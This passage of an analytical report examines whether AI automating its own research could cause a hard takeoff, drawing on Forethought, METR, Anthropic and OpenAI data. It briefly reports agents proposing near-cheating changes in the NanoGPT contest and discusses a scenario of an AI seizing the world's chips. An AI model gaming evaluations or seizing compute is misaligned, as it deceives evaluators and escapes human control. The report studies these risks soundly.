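The minimum cycle length matters because it determines how much each cycle has to achieve. Forethought estimates that effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) has recently grown about tenfold a year. Suppose a hard takeoff requires six years of progress at that rate, a million-fold increase, in six months. If each cycle takes three months, there is time for only two, and each has to bring a thousandfold gain. With one-month cycles, six tenfold gains are enough. Nobody knows how much progress separates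 human level from far superhuman, but shorter cycles make any target easier to reach.

### Ways around long training runs

Eth and Davidson propose several ways to keep training time from slowing the loop. One is for AI researchers to concentrate on scaffolds, prompts and fine-tuning (brief extra training of a finished model). In one analysis they cite, single techniques of this kind often improved results in a particular domain as much as using five times the training compute would have, and occasionally as much as using 100 times. This could speed up the first months after automation, but it is less clear how long it could continue, because Forethought warns that such techniques may have strongly diminishing returns while the underlying model stays the same.

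They also suggest that AI could find new ways to modify parts of an existing model without retraining it, or abandon machine learning for explicitly designed systems like the symbolic AI of earlier decades. Abandoning training would eliminate the delay. But AI near human level would first have to invent a successor to the methods that produced it, so neither idea is a good reason to expect a takeoff this decade.

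The most practical workaround is to shorten training runs. In Eth and Davidson's example, a run takes two months and AI researchers make training 30 times as efficient. A laboratory could use a threefold gain to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. It would also have another reason to choose shorter runs, since when progress is very fast, a model could be out of date before a long run finished.

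Forethought's note on retraining estimates how much this approach slows the acceleration. On its central assumptions, software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole loop to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which requires a sixth doubling and makes the acceleration take about 20 percent longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, the loop needs two, so retraining has the largest effect on the scenarios that would otherwise be the most explosive.

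The 20 percent figure assumes that laboratories gradually shorten their training runs as automation increases. If automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long, the delay is much greater. Forethought also models this case, calculating how long the software takes to reach infinity in the equations.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
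|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion last two to three and a half times as long as it would without retraining. This ratio is more useful than the estimates in months, which come from a simple spreadsheet. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and its text and table give different figures for how much the AI improves in the first 200 days (100-fold and 13-fold). The spreadsheet also treats retraining as continuous, so it leaves out the minimum generation time that Ord expects.

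All these estimates assume that a laboratory can finish a training run faster by dividing it among enough chips. Forethought accepts that retraining could slow the loop much more if this doesn't work, and Eth and Davidson also leave the question open. Adding chips must stop helping at some point, because each step of training depends on the one before. Efficiency gains used to shorten runs don't improve the models, and the gains might be too small to do both. Long training runs are therefore a serious obstacle to a takeoff lasting a few months, but a much smaller one to a takeoff lasting two or three years.

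### How much room software has left

The gains end when there is little left to improve, however short the cycles become. Forethought estimates how far away that point is, starting from the efficiency of human learning. By one estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ calculations over a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumes that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ calculations to train, and then matches a human expert using the same computing power. Human learning would then be 10,000 times as efficient as the AI's training. Because both numbers are uncertain, Forethought widens this to between 100 and a million times, or two to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

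It then asks how much better than human learning the best possible software could be.

| Possible gain over human learning | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Far more data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Extending the differences that make some people cleverer than others | 3 to 10 |
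| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains probably overlap. Adding the gap between the AI's learning and human learning gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of possible improvement, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

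The amount of data is the most important factor and one of the least certain. The Chinchilla results suggest about 20 tokens of training data for each adjustable number in a language model. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections, but at one piece of data per second it receives only about 10⁹ pieces in 30 years. By the Chinchilla rule, a smaller network trained on much more data could match the brain using four to five orders of magnitude less computing power. But nobody knows whether a rule for language models applies to brains, and counting a second of sight and sound as one piece of data is arbitrary. Forethought also acknowledges that there is no precedent for a comparable gain. The largest it cites is a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training GPT-2.

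A hard takeoff would be possible even if the limit were at the near end of the range. Forethought quotes a rough estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold rise in effective compute might provide 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A workforce of 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts would become 30 million, and the gap between each AI and the best human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and an average one. This rise could still be too slow to count as hard, because the limit would slow progress long before software reached it.

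In Forethought's model, r, the returns to research effort, falls by the same amount each time software efficiency doubles, and reaches zero when efficiency hits its limit. Suppose r starts at 1.2, Forethought's median, and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away. Then r drops below 1 after a sixth of that distance, when training is about 70 times as efficient as at the start. Progress slows from then on, although most of the possible improvement is still to come.

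Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress becomes ten times faster in about a year and a half, but this assumes r stays at about 1.4. If r falls as it does in Forethought's model, progress peaks at about twice its starting speed when the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away, five times when it is 11 away, and ten times when it is 16 away. The tenfold pace is therefore at the optimistic end unless r falls more slowly than Forethought assumes. Forethought chose a steady decline for simplicity and says r could equally well stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the limit, or collapse much earlier.

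Ord lists several limits on how capable AI can become besides software efficiency, including the best that neural networks and silicon chips can do, and information that is missing from all available training data. An intelligence explosion could stop well below perfect reasoning, although discussions sometimes assume it would end close to that level, and different explosions could stop at different levels. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some things, and couldn't predict some chaotic systems.

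### Growth spurts

Averages for software as a whole also hide differences between its parts. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very probably improve some parts of model training much more than others, and that progress will therefore come in spurts. They consider two necessary processes whose computing costs add up, so that

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose each uses half the compute at first, and AI can improve only the second.

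| Gain in the second process | Gain in overall efficiency |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.33-fold |
| 10-fold | 1.82-fold |
| 100-fold | 1.98-fold |
| Unlimited | 2-fold |

The first tenfold gain nearly doubles overall efficiency, and the next adds only 9 percent. Early in the spurt, the loop could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, but it would then stall because the other process would be using almost all the compute.

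A component can also stop improving because it is close to its limit, as with code that already uses half of a chip's capacity. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may improve by as much again. If a laboratory's first large gains come from tuning code, its progress could therefore accelerate dramatically, but that would be weak evidence of how fast it will improve over the next year.

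A series of spurts could still add up to a hard takeoff. If AI learned to improve the first process just as the second ran out, another spurt could follow. But the spurts would have to come in quick succession, so AI would have to overcome each new bottleneck within weeks or months. This is harder for bottlenecks such as network design, where no program can quickly check an idea.

### Narrow and broad capability

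The same difference between tasks raises a further problem, which is that the loop could keep accelerating without making AI much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into the loop. Broad capability also accelerates only if

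(total response of algorithmic progress to A) + (change in the effect of A on broad capability) > 1.

The first term is the percentage by which algorithmic progress speeds up when A rises by 1 percent. If it is 1.4, algorithmic efficiency accelerates. The second term is the percentage by which the effect of efficiency gains on broad capability changes when A rises by 1 percent. If it is -0.6, the sum is 0.8, so growth in broad capability slows even as algorithmic progress speeds up.

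This could happen if AI mainly improves at skills that a program can check, such as programming and mathematics. Ord argues that performance on skills without an automatic check may plateau even with unlimited computing power. An AI might then train models at a thousandth of the present cost without becoming much better at running a company, negotiating a treaty or choosing which medical hypothesis to test in a trial.

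Some measures of AI ability would not show the difference. Ord gives the example of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test, but it could still be poor at learning from a few examples, or at creative work that the test doesn't include.

If an AI became far superhuman at optimising algorithms but stayed ordinary at most other work, the result would therefore not be a hard takeoff. It would still have large effects, particularly on software. Cunningham and colleagues note that progress on checkable tasks might eventually spread to other tasks.

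The more of AI research a program can check, the more likely a purely narrow acceleration is. If choosing good research directions requires judgement that only people or expensive experiments can test, AI without that judgement would run out of easy gains and the acceleration would soon end. If AI does acquire that judgement, it would probably help in other fields too. A narrow acceleration could last only if AI research were much easier to check than most other work.

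## What current systems contribute to AI research

AI systems already do much of the daily work at the laboratories that build them, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much. The code AI writes and the tasks people give it are fairly easy to count. But the self-improvement loop depends on how much AI speeds up research, and only rough estimates of that exist.

### Code and delegated work

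Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of its merged code (code accepted for actual use) in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a tool that let Claude write and run code by itself. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

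Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. A valuable change to a training method may take only ten lines. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. But a laboratory without AI probably wouldn't have spent four years of an engineer's time on those errors, so the fixes didn't save four years of research work.

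In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It rates the company's AI research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that by August Claude had reached AL4 for 26 percent of the work. At that level Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Claude didn't reach AL5 in any of the work measured. To do so, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without people.

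Accounts of the starting share differ slightly. Raj puts it at less than 1 percent in February, Chan and colleagues put it at 1 percent in March, and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that it was "effectively nothing" at the start of the year. These accounts can all be true, and they describe the same steep rise over about half a year.

The 26 percent figure is harder to interpret as a measure of Claude's contribution to research. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company accepts that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Claude's share of the work may also differ from its share of the progress. If it leads mostly routine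 tasks, the researchers may still be doing nearly everything that determines how good the next model is.

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has met this goal by its own measurements. AI agents are systems that work through tasks by themselves. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours.

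An agent-workday measures running time, which includes failed attempts and duplicated work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace.

OpenAI's data on how often people intervened are more informative. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to step in at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The "intern"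 is therefore a useful assistant on multi-day tasks, but it often can't finish a day's work without help.

### Tests with a set goal

METR calculates time horizons by estimating how long a human expert would need for each task, then fitting a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The time horizon usually reported is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Anthropic reports that this rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

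A model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily stand in for a researcher for 12 hours. It fails in half its attempts at tasks of that length, and someone has to find out which attempts failed. The tasks also come with a goal and a way to tell success from failure, whereas a researcher often has to work out both.

Anthropic tests each new model it releases on a task close to AI research. It gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times the original speed.

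The comparison with the researcher supports Anthropic's description of this skill as superhuman. But the multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a real-world training speed-up. Engineers have already spent years tuning the code for a frontier training run, so it is unlikely to have room for another fiftyfold gain.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in a research project. Its staff found 129 moments in research sessions from early 2026 when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. They showed Claude models only the work up to the detour and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's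 64 percent of the time.

These moments were chosen because the researchers' decisions had led to detours. In 127 other cases where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If both figures held for Mythos Preview, it would match researchers overall only if about two-thirds of their decisions led to such detours (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 50%). Good researchers probably take fewer detours than that. The increase from 51 to 64 percent over five months is more useful evidence, because both models faced the same moments. The sample is small, but the improvement is probably real.

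In a larger experiment, Anthropic's agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap closed. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Two researchers working 40 hours each at $150 an hour, the wage METR uses for a junior AI researcher, would cost $12,000, so the agents achieved far more at a broadly similar price. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

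AI-generated research has had mixed success with human judges. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that proposed ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually accept more preliminary work than the main conferences. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported two cases in which the original researchers rejected the AI-produced results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they give reason to doubt that high scores on well-defined problems carry over to research that experts have to judge.

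### The NanoGPT speedrun

The most detailed independent evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The models are far smaller than frontier ones, but some ideas also work on larger models. One contributor invented Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights during training, and developers have since used it to train large models such as Kimi K2.

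METR (2026) analyzed the contest's first 77 records and found four that credited an AI agent alongside a person. One agent noticed that the training program had been ignoring a setting for months, which everyone else had missed. The other three improved things like memory access and how the chips share work. All four made training faster, but METR classified none of their ideas as deep.

This is weak evidence that AI can't have deep ideas, because a random sample of recent human records would look similar. The contest also doesn't record failed attempts, how much computing power the agents used or how closely people directed them. The contributions can also be important without being deep. Training became about 31 times as fast overall, and the changes METR classed as shallow or moderate account for a factor of about 21, leaving only about 1.5 for the deeper ones. However, many of the shallow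 changes borrowed methods that researchers elsewhere had worked hard to invent.

In July, METR (2026) used the same contest to compare what agents and people achieve for the same money. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent is better value only below that budget.

METR first estimated the cost of human progress by interviewing two leading contributors and having a language model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods suggested that each 1 percent gain in speed took roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then ran six AI models, starting from a March 2026 record with a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 H100s for experiments.

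GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress; their apparent gains came from slight variation in training times between runs. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent faster, equivalent to one or two typical human contributions. A full run with Opus 4.8 cost $10,000, or about $6,700 per 1 percent gain, more than two and a half times the estimated cost of the same gain from humans.

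Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, or $7,000 to $9,000 for a full run. The two human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. METR blames the higher spending on its own setup, which gave the agents constant access to many chips and probably encouraged waste. It expects a better setup would make the same gains cheaper but probably not larger.

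The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes and judged about 70 percent of the ideas good enough to merge, but these accounted for only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. He particularly liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data, but described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variants, most of them small changes to the same few settings. Some of the rejected ideas were close to cheating, such as stopping training the moment the model first touched the target.

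The horizons depend heavily on the estimated price of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1 percent gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed cost multiplies the horizon of Opus 4.8 by 120, so neither dollar figure is reliable. The estimate of human hours could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since contributors reported their hours from memory and the language model's estimates agreed poorly with their answers. The finding that the agents gained only 1 to 1.5 percent doesn't depend on the assumed cost or the estimate of human hours.

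That finding has limits. The starting code already included improvements by AI agents, which may have left fewer for the tested agents to find. But the results could also be too favourable, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they train their models on NanoGPT. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The study also measured agents working alone, whereas laboratories mostly use them alongside researchers.

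The contest data also provide evidence about r, the returns to research effort. The cost of human labor for each further 1 percent speedup hardly changed as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. In the Jones equation, this would put β near zero, so ideas would not be getting harder to find and r would be enormous. METR doubts that the cost stays this flat over a wider range, and the early records support that doubt. Before about the nineteenth record, when contributors were mostly importing known techniques, a 1 percent speedup cost only about $200.

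### Apple-picking

Mythos Preview made the training program in Anthropic's test 52 times as fast, while Opus 4.8 made the NanoGPT training code only 1.5 percent faster. The models differ, but the larger difference is that Anthropic's test leaves far more room for improvement. Dozens of people had already spent almost two years optimising the NanoGPT code.

METR explains this pattern with what it calls the apple-picking model. In this model, improvements are apples at different heights on a tree, and an agent can reach only the low ones. It picks those quickly and cheaply but then runs out, while a slower person with a ladder can keep going. Paying for a second run of the same agent doesn't double the harvest, because the first run has already taken most of the apples it could reach.

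The model also implies that work by other agents should reduce what a new agent can find, because agents tend to find the same easy improvements. Earlier human work shouldn't affect how well agents do compared with people, because people find improvements of every difficulty and leave fewer for both. An agent would therefore find little to improve in a laboratory's code if similar agents had already worked on it, even if much could still be improved.

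A laboratory therefore can't get very far in the self-improvement loop by running more copies of the same agent, because the loop needs each new model to achieve more than the last. The NanoGPT runs show some sign of this, as GPT-5 found nothing and the newer GPT-5.5 found about 1 percent. METR expects that agents will eventually remain better value than people at any budget, so there will no longer be an expenditure horizon. If that were true across AI research, AI would have reached near human level as defined here.

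NanoGPT takes less than two minutes to train, so an agent can find good settings by trying 650 variants. That approach would help little with changes that a laboratory can test only with an expensive training run.

### How much faster researchers work

Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of one researcher or a whole laboratory. Most published figures are individual researchers' estimates of their own uplift.

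In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. METR cites a similar figure from the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's document describing the model's abilities and risks. METR's own 2026 survey found an uplift of 1.4 to 2 times. Both organisations urge caution about the results, and Anthropic expects the true figure for its staff was somewhat lower.

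People are poor at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks software developers could use AI on, and found that they could do worse with it than without it. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so that result is little evidence of how much AI helps now. But METR has also found that developers overestimate the benefit of AI, and there is no reason to think that better tools have made their estimates more accurate.

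Surveys are even less reliable when their samples are small. In one described in the Mythos Preview card, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffold. If three people had answered differently, the result could have been 6 or 39 percent instead of 22 percent. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) similarly found that a survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

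Anthropic has since estimated how much AI speeds up its research as a whole. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company's August risk report says that AI makes its research significantly faster, but that it doesn't yet believe the work is moving twice as fast. This estimate is the most relevant one for the loop because it concerns the speed of the research rather than one person's output. Anthropic also publishes much larger numbers about its own code. The estimate is the company's own judgement, and outsiders can't check it.

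Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reported uplift from AI to estimate how much more capable AI helps research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, and estimate that each extra point has raised research productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. That is below the 15 percent they calculate is needed for self-sustaining acceleration, though they think the effect has been growing. In a note for METR, two of them describe the effect of greater capability on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in their model.

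*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing data are insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of them come from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

### From more code to faster progress

The reported gains are eightfold for code, fourfold for a researcher's output, and less than twofold for research as a whole. A simple calculation shows why the gain can shrink as the measure broadens.

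Suppose a researcher spends half of a 100-hour project writing and debugging code, and the other half choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes 56.25 hours under Amdahl's law, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast.

If everyone in the laboratory worked 1.8 times as fast, software progress would speed up by less than that, because they would still share the same chips for experiments. Forethought estimates that researchers who think 30 times as fast would make software progress about 5.5 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 30. If the same relationship holds here, software progress would be about 1.3 times as fast, the square root of 1.8. If software supplies half of AI progress and growing computing power supplies the other half, AI progress as a whole would be (1.3 + 1)/2, or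 about 1.2, times as fast.

| What gets faster | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 8 |
| A researcher's projects | 1.8 |
| The laboratory's software progress | 1.3 |
| AI progress as a whole | 1.2 |

The equal split between coding and other work is an assumption. If AI also helps to plan experiments and interpret results, the gain is larger, and if researchers have to spend time checking what AI wrote, it is smaller. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck. With the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's employees reported, the same calculation gives software progress that is twice as fast and overall AI progress that is 1.5 times as fast. That is close to the upper limit Anthropic gave in August, though Anthropic thinks the fourfold figure is somewhat too high.

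The number of experiments has similar problems as a measure. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. It adds that its available computing power has grown significantly since 2025, which could explain part of the increase. It also says that research probably won't speed up as much as these measures suggest. An experiment is also less valuable if a researcher runs it only because an agent made it easy to set up.

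### How near human level AI is

Current systems range from superhuman to far below human, depending on the kind of research work.

| Type of work | Current systems compared with good researchers |
|---|---|
| Writing code for a clear purpose | About as good, and much faster |
| Making code faster when it has plenty of room for improvement | Superhuman |
| Improving methods that experts have already optimised | Real but small gains, at a higher cost |
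| Tasks of several hours or days with a set goal | Often successful, usually with some human help |
| Choosing the next step in an investigation | Better when the researcher is going wrong, worse when the researcher is doing well |
| Deciding what to research and which results to trust | Well below human level, with little direct testing |

To be near human level, AI must also do the work at a similar cost to people. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50 percent time horizon for about 3 percent of what people would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as tasks have got longer. If that is the cost of one attempt and half of attempts fail, a success costs about 6 percent, plus the time spent checking it. At OpenAI, the median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day, about half the cost of eight hours of work at METR's wage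 of $150 an hour. Cost is therefore unlikely to limit automation of tasks AI can already do. However, agents cost more than people on the NanoGPT code, where most of the easy gains had already been made.

Anthropic argues that AI may not need much research judgement to speed up progress. It says that paradigm-shifting ideas such as the Transformer come years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If AI did all of that and people only set the direction, each researcher could steer far more work. Anthropic also thinks AI could acquire judgement, as it has acquired other skills it once lacked.

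Fairly ordinary improvements produced most of the speed-up in the NanoGPT records. But the contributors whom METR interviewed spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and implementing a good idea was usually quick once they had found it. AI has made implementation much faster, and where experiments are cheap, it can make up for weak judgement by trying many more ideas. In frontier research, where a single test can be very expensive, a laboratory still needs people to decide which ideas are worth trying.

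## Whether a fast takeoff could happen without this loop

The evidence so far is about whether self-improvement is enough to produce a hard takeoff. Whether a hard takeoff requires self-improvement is a separate question. To show that it doesn't, a development would have to start a hard takeoff by the end of 2031 even if AI never improved its own algorithms. Developments that only strengthen the self-improvement loop or start it sooner don't count.

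### More computing power

Growing compute has driven much of the recent progress in AI, so it is the most obvious alternative to this loop. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that production of AI chips doubles roughly every year and that frontier companies have 3 to 4 times as much compute each year as the year before. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) says training compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year.

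This growth is extraordinarily fast, but it is already part of the trend that a hard takeoff would have to exceed. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that a jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute. If algorithms did not improve and training compute kept growing at 4.2 times a year, one such jump would take 4.8 years. In six months, compute would only double. The growth is also unlikely to speed up much by itself, since Cunningham and colleagues expect that shortages of power or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, may hold it back.

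In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI suddenly gets hold of far more computing power without waiting for new chips. But the number of existing chips limits how much it can gain. If a laboratory had a tenth of the world's AI compute and its AI somehow gained control of the rest, it would have ten times as much. That increase is worth about a year of recent progress, counting better algorithms as well as added compute. The AI could also use the extra chips to run more AIs that do AI research, which might achieve much more, but that gain would depend on the loop.

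### Chips, factories and the wider economy

AI could also improve the supply of chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe two such feedback loops in addition to the software one. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research now done at companies such as Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. Better chips allow more and better AI, which designs better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories, mine the materials and make more robots.

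| What AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | Months, to train new models | About 50% | About 10¹²-fold |
| Chip research | Many months, to adapt factories and print new chips | About 65% | About 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | About 80% | About 10⁵-fold on Earth |

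Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call these numbers very rough, and the percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation. Still, it matters that the loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest.

Chip research has had much higher returns than software research. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2011 while the computing power of a chip grew a million-fold. That is nearly five doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment, compared with Forethought's median of 1.2 for software. (The article also calls this a fivefold increase per doubling of investment, but its own figures imply nearly 30-fold.) The case for chip production is simpler, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots as long as there are enough materials.

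However, high returns don't make the cycle short. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that it takes about 12 months to print as many chips as already exist. Suppose AI designed a chip ten times as powerful as today's, and every factory switched to it at once. After six months the new chips would number about 41 percent of the old stock, and total computing power would be about five times as high. Even this generous case would bring forward only a little over a year of growth in compute at the recent rate. To expand production faster, companies need new factories, which take years to build and equip.

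The economic loop, in which better AI earns more revenue that pays for more chips, has similar delays. 80,000 Hours reports that AI companies' revenues have been growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, somewhat faster than their compute. It also estimates that a chip costing $2 an hour to run could earn $20 or even $200 an hour if it did a knowledge worker's job. A company with that margin would buy every chip it could find, but extra money doesn't make chip factories and data centers much faster to build.

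Robots would eventually loosen this limit. The article suggests the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could be converted to make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. In an Epoch AI model it cites, a general-purpose robot costing less than $10,000 would make the economy grow 30 percent a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) uses the same 30 percent as its mark of "explosive" growth. That would be very fast for an economy, but output would still take 2.6 years to double. According to 80,000 Hours, people who expect chips and robots to drive the takeoff mostly expect it to build up over 5 to 20 years.

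In a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone may not. This finding concerns the output of the whole economy, which could double every few years without AI going from human level to far superhuman in a few months.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think AI could shorten the delays. They point out that fruit flies, each with a working brain, can double in number in about a day under good conditions. If machines could reproduce nearly as fast, factories would stop being a serious limit. But a fruit fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs the way a chip can, and nobody knows how to build machines that reproduce that quickly. In the fastest of their three scenarios, a large software explosion comes first and provides the technology that speeds up the factories, so the software loop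 would already have produced the hard takeoff.

AI will probably be able to do AI research some time before it can run a chip company's research or production, which also makes these loops poor substitutes for the software loop. AI research takes place on computers, and laboratories have plenty of data on how their own staff do it. Chip research relies more on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge that experts pass on in person, and chip production also needs advanced robots. If the software loop had failed to take off by the time AI could run a chip company's research, AI progress would have to wait for hardware.

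### How hardware could rescue a weak software loop

A software loop that fades on a fixed stock of chips could still accelerate if better AI also led to more computing power. Suppose that each doubling of A eventually brings κ (kappa) extra doublings of computing power, through better chip designs and through revenue that pays for more chips. Research labour then grows as A^(1+κ) instead of A, so the condition for acceleration in the Jones equation changes from r > 1 to

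r × (1 + κ) > 1.

If r is 0.7, κ has to be above 0.43, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would have to produce about 35 percent more computing power. That seems modest for an industry whose output already doubles every year.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a more general condition of this kind. In their model, research in each sector can raise the productivity of research in other sectors, and higher output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to recent trends in AI, automating all software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

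The 5 percent is the surprising part of this result, because weak loops elsewhere in the economy can apparently make a large difference when software research is fully automated. An estimated r of 0.8 or 0.9 therefore doesn't imply that AI progress will fade, since almost nobody expects the stock of chips to stay fixed.

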